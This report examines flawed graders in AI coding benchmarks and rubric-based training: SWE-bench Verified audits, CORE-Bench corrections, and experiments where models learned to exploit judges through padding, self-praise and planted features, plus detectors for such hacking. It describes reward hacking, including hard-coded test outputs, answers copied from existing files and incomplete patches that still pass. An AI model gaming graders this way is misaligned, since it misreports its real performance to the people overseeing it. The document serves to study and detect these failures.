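OpenAI ran the largest well-documented review of this kind in 2024, on tasks from SWE-bench. Each task's instruction is a real bug report or feature request from a public code project. The reference solution is the pull request (the set of code changes) that the project's developers used to resolve it, and the key tests are the ones they added in that pull request. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for anyone else's.

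OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three reviewers for each task. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with care. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked the reviewers two main questions, each with a score from 0 to 3:

- Does the issue say enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution?
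- Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests?

A score of 2 or 3 counted as severe. Reviewers had to justify each score in writing. They could not follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because the model would not have access to either.

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores, so a single severe score was enough to discard a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

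One discarded task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The writer of the issue reported that a function ignored its "copy" argument and asked whether they were missing something. The test required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing their fix. An agent that made the argument work as its name suggests would have failed.

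GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Scores also rose among tasks that reviewers had rated equally difficult, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and did not simply favour easy ones. The 68.3% figure may overstate the share of flawed tasks, because one mistaken objection could remove a sound task, and OpenAI itself calls the filter "likely to be overzealous".

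OpenAI asked reviewers specifically whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Only a general question about other major issues covered tests that accept wrong solutions, so a task with lenient tests could easily get through the screening.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified and were improving slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

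OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions the instruction does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
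| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's class diagrams to include the types declared in the code. The developers' fix added a helper function, get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. That name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named helper fails as soon as the test file loads.

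A wide test came from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function nthroot_mod finds a number x for which

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

When p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, and the function missed it. For example, it should return 0 for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The instruction describes only this bug, but the pull request fixed three separate issues, and its notes also list support for composite moduli. The tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug they were told about and failed the tests for the other two.

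*PAIChecker (2026)* traces errors like this to how developers build such benchmarks. They pair an issue with the pull request that resolved it, but the pull request may have been meant to do more than fix that issue.

### Why the audit found false rejects

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them, which favours graders that reject correct answers. A grader that accepts wrong answers makes a task look easy, so such tasks rarely entered the sample. The 59.4% figure therefore describes false rejects and does not measure how often the tests accept wrong patches.

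The figure does not apply to the other 362 tasks either, because o3 solved those consistently, which it would have been unlikely to do if their tests rejected most correct solutions. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, which is best read as a minimum.

Some strict tests may also have escaped detection because a model remembered the details they required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. When models use this kind of memory to pass a grader with an unstated assumption, the high pass rate hides the flaw.

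Earlier reviewers had found fewer flaws. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above it. The samples and standards differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the number of people who reviewed each task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the older estimate, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

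OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited as well.

### Reading answers that had passed

To find false accepts, reviewers have to start from answers that passed. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) did this for SWE-agent running GPT-4, then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. Of its 286 tasks marked as solved, the team kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three members independently compared each patch with the developers' fix, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

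| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the reference | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference | 15 | 6.0% |

The 78 incomplete, incorrect or misplaced fixes, 31% of the total, are suspected false accepts. The 82 leaked solutions are a separate problem, since a copied fix can be correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* points out that a leak changes what the benchmark measures if it claims to test how well models infer fixes from ordinary bug reports. Brand and Denain reply that these reports are realistic because people who report bugs often suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in issue comments, which OpenAI's set-up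 does not show to the model.

Aleithan and colleagues' verdicts rely heavily on the reference, and at least one looks mistaken. The task was to make Django's OrderedSet, which stores its members as dictionary keys, reversible. The developers' fix reverses the dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. They call the agent's patch incorrect and write that the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should give the same result. Their category for patches that change different files from the reference is also doubtful, since developers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

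An incomplete fix in another Django task is a more persuasive example. The developers' code raises an error only after checking that an event loop, which schedules asynchronous work, exists and is running. Aleithan and colleagues report that the agent's patch lacked both checks and still passed.

They conclude that the agent's true success rate on SWE-bench was 3.97% (91 of 2,294 tasks), not 12.47% (286 tasks). Part of that drop comes from treating the 35 patches they never reviewed as failures. The paper also gives 5.49%, which matches counting those 35 as correct. If only the 251 reviewed patches are counted, removing just the suspected false accepts lowers the rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

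Aleithan and colleagues also looked at SWE-bench Verified, where the same agent had passed 112 tasks. They judged 14 of the patches incorrect and 11 incomplete, so 22% were suspected false accepts, even though human reviewers had already screened the tasks. Yu and colleagues later found tests that were too weak on 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 2024 reviewers had not been asked to look for this error in particular, so these cases reflect their instructions more than their skill.

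According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, manual review finds failures that generated tests are unlikely to expose. TestJack's results weaken that claim. Manual inspection is also expensive because, as Yao and colleagues point out, experts must repeat it for every new agent, model version and run.

### Requirements that live in domain policy

Some requirements appear in neither the instruction nor the tests because everyone in the field is supposed to know them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task says to issue a refund, but company policy also requires the agent to confirm it with the customer first and report it afterwards. If the grader checks only for the refund in the database, an agent that skips both steps gets full marks. A reviewer who has worked in customer service would look for tests of both steps, but one who has only the task's text might not.

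Veritas writes graders automatically, so it has no human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues gave it a library of 19,603 domain rules instead. Most are finance and law rules from PRBench, a collection of rubrics written by professionals. Another 77 entries on airlines and 698 on banking come from τ²-bench's own material. The model that writes the grader searches the library's files and uses only the rules that apply to its task. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a model given the full list in its prompt would apply the rules indiscriminately. They switch the library on only when the grader can see the conversation, since the rules concern what an agent did or said.

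In one τ²-bench task, a customer with silver status books a basic economy flight and asks to use all of her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag, but the model writing the grader can't see it. Without Veritas's additions, Claude Code searched the existing bookings, found no basic economy passenger with a bag, and wrote a grader that required zero bags and so rejected a correct booking. With the additions, Claude Code found a library rule from another task that gives silver members two free bags in economy. It reasoned that basic economy probably allows one fewer and that the customer's request implied at least one, and it wrote a grader that accepted the booking.

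The model still had to guess, and the additions included more than the library. To isolate the library's effect, Zhang and colleagues removed it from the full system. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted any missing verdict as an error. On τ²-bench, κ fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the differences of 0.04 and 0.08 they saw between repeated runs of other set-ups.

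So a model can apply domain policy once someone has written it down. But the airline rules come from the same benchmark as the test, though from different tasks, so a company in a new field would first need people to write its rules. Those 77 entries are also requirements that τ²-bench states in plain language for its own tasks. Checking them takes a model judge, and no task counts that judge's verdict toward the reward, so an agent can ignore a requirement and still get full marks unless another check covers it.

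### Why reviewers miss flaws

The 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed in 2026 had each passed three reviewers in 2024. None of those reviewers can have given a severe score, because one such score would have removed the task. Their instructions warned about tests that rely on a new function name the issue does not mention, which is the flaw in the Pylint task. The reviewers had also been told to open the pull request, which for the SymPy task lists the three issues it fixes.

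The review instructions may have been part of the problem. They told reviewers to study the pull request before rating the issue, and then to imagine working from the issue alone. People who know something find it hard to judge what others could work out without it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A reviewer who has just seen get_annotation in the fix may find the name an obvious choice. Task authors have the same trouble with their own solutions, which Tu and colleagues call solution fixation. OpenAI did not test whether reviewers who read the issue first would have caught more flaws.

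Fatigue probably matters too. In *SPICE*, Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2024 procedure on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar dataset for training. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 882 hours over seven weeks. Each review took 20 to 40 minutes, and switching to a new project could take two more hours. All seven reported significant burnout, though the study did not measure whether tired reviewers missed more.

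The reviewers also disagreed often. Bhatia and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Bhatia and colleagues treat anything below 0.67 as unreliable, and their weekly scores never reached that level. The scores for OpenAI's published labels from 2024 were also below that, at 0.41 for whether the tests were fair and between 0.21 and 0.24 for whether the issue was clear. Bhatia and colleagues agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length, and least in the week when they reviewed a project whose subject they did not know well.

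Automated labels do not settle these disagreements. SPICE, the tool Bhatia and colleagues built to apply OpenAI's criteria, identified unsolvable tasks with 67% accuracy against the 2024 labels. Another tool, PAIChecker, looks for mismatches between an issue and its pull request. On the 644 tasks that both tools examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281. Both flagged 78 of these tasks, compared with about 62 expected by chance. The tools look for different faults, so this mainly shows how much the results depend on the definition of a flaw.

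Random disagreement cannot easily explain what the 2024 screening missed. Suppose half of the original tasks had unfair tests, and each reviewer independently noticed a real flaw 70% of the time and objected to 10% of the sound tasks. At least one of the three would then object to 62% of tasks, and α would be about 0.38. Both figures are close to the real ones, 61.1% and 0.41. A flawed task would survive only if all three reviewers missed the flaw, so the share of flawed tasks among the survivors would be

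(0.5 × 0.3³) / (0.5 × 0.3³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 3.6%

In 2026 OpenAI reviewed only some of the 500 tasks and found narrow or wide tests on 75, or 15% of all 500. The engineers in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard than the 2024 reviewers. OpenAI had also kept as many of the hardest tasks as it could, and those may have had more flaws. Another likely explanation is that the 2024 reviewers tended to miss the same flaws, as people would if they had all studied the fix before reading the issue. In that case, adding more reviewers with the same instructions would help less than asking one of them to read the issue first.

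## Task wording and rubrics that invite shortcuts

A reviewer can check every test against the instruction and still approve a bad task if the instruction describes the wrong goal. A rubric can fail in the same way if it lists the wrong criteria. Human review should therefore have its greatest advantage over automated probing in finding exploitable task framing and rubric loopholes, because these flaws can exist even when the grader runs exactly as its author wrote it.

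### "Fix the bug" and "make the tests pass"

Suppose a function returns the wrong shipping price for heavy parcels, and the only test uses a 30 kg parcel. One agent corrects the formula, while another adds a line that returns the expected price whenever the weight is 30.

| Instruction | Corrected formula | Canned price for 30 kg |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the bug in the shipping prices" | Follows the instruction, reward 1 | Breaks the instruction, reward 1 |
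| "Make the tests pass" | Follows the instruction, reward 1 | Arguably follows the instruction, reward 1 |

All four rewards are the same, so a probe that looks only at rewards cannot distinguish the two instructions. Under the first instruction, an auditor can test a 40 kg parcel and quote the requirement that the canned price violates. The second instruction contains no such requirement, so TestJack's reviewer, which takes the instruction as its sole authority, would have good reason to reject the 40 kg test. The ETL task would have the same problem if its instruction were to load the records "so that the five counts match".

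Rewording the instruction makes returning a hard-coded price a clear violation, but the agent still earns the reward for it unless the author also adds a test with a different weight.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR compared test results with human reviewers' judgments of whether agents' code was good enough to merge into a project without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for missing core functionality, thin test coverage, missing documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did substantially worse under this kind of grading than under automatic scoring. Part of that drop comes from the reviewers' higher standard, since an agent told to make the tests pass has no reason to write documentation. Only the patches that passed the tests without the core functionality are false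 accepts.

### A target that the grader does not accept

The METR tasks mentioned earlier have the opposite fault, because they asked agents to reach a score that the grader required them to exceed. Suppose a task asks an agent to get 90 of 100 hidden cases right. An agent that stops at 90, as instructed, fails, while one that ignores the target and reaches 96 passes. Training with the same grader would reinforce ignoring stated targets.

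Neither METR nor Anthropic, which reported the fault, has published how much it changed any model's score. METR (2026) revised its task suite that January, removing 15 of 170 tasks and updating 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's estimated time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rose by 55%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. But METR also added 73 tasks, so these increases can't be credited to the repairs.

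A model could probably find the threshold fault. The instruction uses "reach" while the code tests for "greater than", and BenchGuard prompts a model to look for this kind of mismatch. But a review of suspicious successes could easily miss it. METR describes running each task six times, flagging possible reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and having several people review the flagged runs. An agent that stops at the target and fails has not hacked anything, so somebody also has to read the failed runs.

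Reading a transcript doesn't always settle whether a shortcut is legitimate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench where Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the solution. Anthropic considers it better for the customer, but the airline might object to it.

### The CORE-Bench transcripts

CORE-Bench, the reproducibility benchmark, has the best-documented corrections, which its developers describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them that Opus 4.5 did far better with different software around it and that some grades were wrong. They spent three days checking his results.

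| Set-up for Opus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| The developers' own agent software, original grading | 42% |
| Claude Code, original grading | 78% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95% |

On this account, the corrected grading added 17 of the 53 points, and the switch to Claude Code added the other 36.

Some of the grading errors came from a reasonable statistical rule. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, which has the form

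x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/3)

Here x̄ is the mean of the three results, s is their standard deviation and t is a constant. If the code gives the same result every time, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only by rounding fails. In other tasks the question was vague, and the grader rejected a valid interpretation. The developers read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online.

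The benchmark's developers write that such errors were hard to see when they built it, because the best agents then scored about 20%. Stronger agents solved tasks by correct methods that the developers had not expected. This is a reason to read transcripts as well as task files, since a reviewer who reads only the files has to imagine those other methods.

The reported corrections all concerned answers that the grader had failed. The developers recommended manual checks for the "last mile" of unsolved tasks, and reading failures mostly reveals graders that are too strict, as it did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined the successes as well. They gave a language model written descriptions of three kinds of fault to look for in the transcripts:

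- The grader failed the answer, but the agent did the task and its answer was right.
- The grader passed the answer, but the agent didn't reproduce the paper or did the wrong final calculation.
- The agent could have read the answer from a file that already contained the result.

People then inspected every failed task and every task that the model had flagged. The audit found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Reviewing only the failed tasks would probably have missed the shortcuts. For example, an agent could answer a question about a paper's results by finding the number in an existing output file, without running any code. A grader that compares numbers would accept the answer because it is correct. The model searched the logs for faults that people had defined.

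Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added 10 new ones, for a total of 39. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with the developers' own software, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to about 8. The two gaps are hard to compare because there are so few tasks and because both the tasks and the settings changed, but faults in the tasks may explain some of the gain that the developers first credited to Claude Code. The surrounding software still matters for other models. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the developers' software and 94.9% with OpenAI's.

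Reading transcripts has drawbacks too. Anthropic lists the time it takes, uneven coverage and tired reviewers.

### How criteria become a score

Developers use rubrics where no test can settle whether an answer is good, such as medical advice or writing. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual version:

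R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

The following rubric is invented. A user asks how to treat a sprained ankle at home, and three answers compete.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, accurate answer | Long answer with an unsafe dose | Vague answer, strict judge | Vague answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
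| Says to rest the ankle and ice it for up to 20 minutes at a time | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names signs of a possible fracture | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives no unsafe painkiller dose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The long answer outscores the short one because its padding, a routine line about seeing a doctor, gains two points, while its dangerous advice loses only one. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so this is strictly a rubric loophole. The vague answer says that rest and ice help and that the user should watch for "anything unusual". A strict judge gives it little credit, but a lenient one treats mentioning a topic as meeting the criterion, which is a judge error like those on MCP-Atlas.

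A model can also gain points by praising its own answer, for example by ending with a note that the answer covers everything the user needs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models in training wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judge.

### Training against weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate judge errors from rubric loopholes. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but was not used in training. In a test before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria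 and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked what share of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

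If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 100, and all three panel members reject criteria with a combined weight of 39 from that set, the rate is 39%.

| Field | Judge used in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
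| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. By the end, most of what the judge newly credited in either field was work that three stronger models all rejected. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 in the weak-judge run and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, but they kept improving with the strong judge. Two larger versions of the model, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts, showed the same pattern.

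Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why each error happened and grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it. In 35%, it counted something the answer had only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The most common specific error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, even though the grading prompt included a general rule to credit a criterion only if every part held. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in similar proportions.

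The panel's members agree with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they may miss the same errors as the judges they were checking. Each set-up also had only one training run.

### A rubric that pays for completeness

The strong judge did not fix the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with that judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The scores given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows.

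| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

To explain this, the researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for truth or for the absence of something bad held 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, these changes mean that answers gained about 13 points out of 100 by including more and lost about 0.2 points by being wrong or breaking a constraint more often. The numbers in the sprained-ankle rubric above follow a similar pattern.

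After training, the answers also became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not train a model on rubrics with different weights. The conciseness score might reflect the judges' taste, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain that way. No people compared the two sets of answers.

Physician-written rubrics have a milder version of the same imbalance. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the rubric weight is for including content and 22.5% is for leaving content out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Having people write the rubric therefore does not remove the loophole, though physicians seem to leave a smaller one.

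### Planted preferences

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit a judge, so detectors are hard to test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the group that built BenchJack) therefore planted a flaw in the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it appeared. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, received only the total, but the researchers could see both scores.

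The experiments tested four features (particular words, a fixed format, a tone of blessing, and self-praise) on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there by chance.

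The researchers tracked the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They dated the start of hacking to the step where both had passed a threshold. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that answers which did the task well were more likely to have the feature.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step where hacking began | Points lost on a related benchmark |
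|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| HealthBench | Tone of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |

The last column compares each model with one trained the same way without the bonus. The VerInstruct comparison uses IFBench, a test of instruction following, and the medical comparison uses HealthBench.

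Within each set of tasks, the model found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers, which makes sense because training was already reinforcing those answers. Self-praise took longest to find and did the most damage. The pattern is only suggestive, since there are just three points for each set of tasks, but it held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

An audit before training can miss a rubric weakness that takes hundreds of training steps to appear. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge, often hardly changed, so a developer watching only that benchmark might not have noticed anything wrong.

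### What automated detectors found and what they had to know

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested several detectors on the six hacked runs. Their own detector, an agent called RHDA, compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it appears and narrows down when it began. They compared it with Claude Code and with simple monitors that read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps.

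| Detector | Runs where it reported hacking | Total error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, with two different Qwen models | 6 of 6 | 120 and 167 steps |
| Claude Code with a Qwen model | 6 of 6 | 198 steps |
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 steps |
| Monitor that reads the reasoning | 3 of 6 | 217 steps, over 3 runs |
| The same monitor, also shown the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps, over 3 runs |

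RHDA and Claude Code were given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus or what it rewarded. In many cases they could still describe the shortcut. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, several of them reported that the model was stuffing its answers with "empower". This is strong evidence that automated tools can also catch rubric hacking.

The detectors still had considerable help. They were instructed to look for reward hacking, and RHDA had tools for checking the signatures of known shortcuts. They also had the complete record of a training run, so they could look for changes over time. Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. One version of Claude Code wrongly attributed the self-praise on VerInstruct to formatting, and another wrongly attributed the word-stuffing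 to longer answers. Each run also had only one planted preference, whereas a real judge has many.

Five of the researchers read 120 answers and rated how strongly each one showed the planted shortcut. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.90, compared with at most 0.41 in the 2024 SWE-bench screening. But the raters had studied examples first and had the shortcut's definition to refer to. The audit therefore shows that people agree about a shortcut once someone has described it, but not how often they would have noticed it unprompted.

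Mahmoud and colleagues tested two automatic signals on their own runs. The exploitation rate needs the rubric and three calls to frontier models for every criterion and prompt at each checkpoint. A cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, needs only the rubric and the trained model's own probabilities. The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample some answers, and compare how likely those answers are with and without the rubric:

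Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)]

The average is per token, the unit of text that a model processes. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model increasingly answers as if it had seen the rubric. It tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, a developer who stopped training at Δ's peak would have stopped while the training reward was still climbing.

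However, Δ cannot expose a loophole in the rubric, because it measures how well the model has learned that same rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The panel's scores with the rubric have the same limit. Asking the same models to judge without the rubric did reveal the problem. They needed two sets of answers and a list of general qualities to rate, but no hint about which criteria were missing.

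*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. This may make it harder for the model to learn one judge's habits, but it cannot add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the rubric's weights, adding criteria against specific faults, or updating the rubric as the model changes, but they did not test any of these.

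## Business-logic flaws that security scanners miss

A rubric that rewards padding runs exactly as written, as does software with a business-logic flaw. Security testers have spent years trying to build tools that find such flaws.

*Business logic vulnerability*, published by the web security foundation OWASP, defines business-logic flaws as ways of using an application's legitimate processes that harm the organisation running it. It gives the example of a shop that hands over a product before verifying the payment. According to *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, tools struggle to find these flaws because the operations involved "do not produce clear errors or undefined behavior at the code level". *Testing for business logic*, part of OWASP's guide for security testers, claims that no vulnerability scanner can detect them and that nobody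 can automate the search.

The claim that scanners miss business-logic flaws needs some care. OWASP warns that people too often apply the label to anything a scanner can't find, and that usage makes the claim true by definition. The boundaries of the class are also unclear, since OWASP excludes brute-forcing a password recovery scheme while MITRE includes weak password recovery. OWASP's rule of thumb is more useful than either list: if you have to understand the business to see the flaw, it is probably a business-logic flaw.

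### A coupon that works twice

Suppose an online shop offers a $20-off coupon, SAVE20, that the owner intends each customer to use once. A customer sends four requests.

| Request | Shop's reply | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Add a $100 coat to the basket | Success | $100 |
| Apply SAVE20 | Success | $80 |
| Apply SAVE20 again | Success | $60 |
| Pay $60 | Order confirmed | $0 |

Each request is valid by itself. The coupon exists and has not expired, and the third request is identical to the second. The shop reports no error and records a paid order, but it has lost $20. A customer who applied the coupon five times would get the coat for free.

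Microweber, software for building websites and shops, accepted a single-use coupon repeatedly before version 1.2.11, according to the public vulnerability database entry *GHSA-3p9j-442x-hjp7* (OSV, 2022). MITRE's *CWE-837* describes the general flaw, in which a program fails to stop someone from repeating an action that they should perform only once. Its examples include polls that count several votes from one person and a ticket site that let a user lock the same seat more than once.

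The usual automated methods report nothing here, each for its own reason.

A typical static analysis rule flags user input that reaches a database command unchecked. Suppose a shop's code looks up a coupon, confirms that it is valid and subtracts $20, but never checks whether the order has already used the coupon. Every line is correct, and no general rule requires such a check before a subtraction. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger surveyed 246 static security analysers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) and found that most target a small set of well-known weaknesses, such as injected commands and memory errors. Somebody could write a rule for this shop's coupons, but anyone who thought to write it would already have noticed the flaw.

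Fuzzing sends the shop strange coupon codes, and the shop correctly rejects them. A fuzzer that sends requests in random order might well apply SAVE20 twice and trigger the flaw. It would still report nothing, because it only detects crashes and error messages, and the shop returns "Success".

A tester could also look for contradictions between runs, for instance by requiring that a repeated request has no further effect. Using the coupon a second time breaks this rule, but so does adding a second coat to the basket, which the shop wants customers to do. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (Pellegrino and Balzarotti, 2014) makes the same comparison. A person sees the difference at once, but a scanner can't without a model of the application.

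A scanner can miss a flaw that lets a customer skip from the first step of a checkout to the third, because each page loads normally. Only someone who knows that the second step is payment can identify the flaw.

### How much of the problem scanners miss

Vulnerability databases are a poor source for counting these flaws. MITRE prohibits using its business-logic category to classify real vulnerabilities because it regards categories as informal groupings. The Microweber entry has "Business Logic Errors" in its title but lists no weakness numbers.

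The best counts come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules, because auditors publish many of their reports and researchers write up the large thefts. Another advantage, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the group behind Veritas) point out in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, is that functional mistakes in a smart contract become security flaws, since a wrong output often means that somebody loses money. In ordinary software, security flaws take a limited number of forms, and a wrong output is usually a separate problem.

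Groce, Feist and colleagues (2019) examined 246 findings from 23 paid audits by the security company Trail of Bits in *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts*. The auditors used automated tools on all but two of the projects, but most findings came from people reading code, and the auditors explicitly credited a tool for only four in their reports. The researchers then estimated how many of the findings a tool could plausibly have made.

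| Method | All 246 findings | The 27 that were severe and easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 65 (26%) | 9 (33%) |
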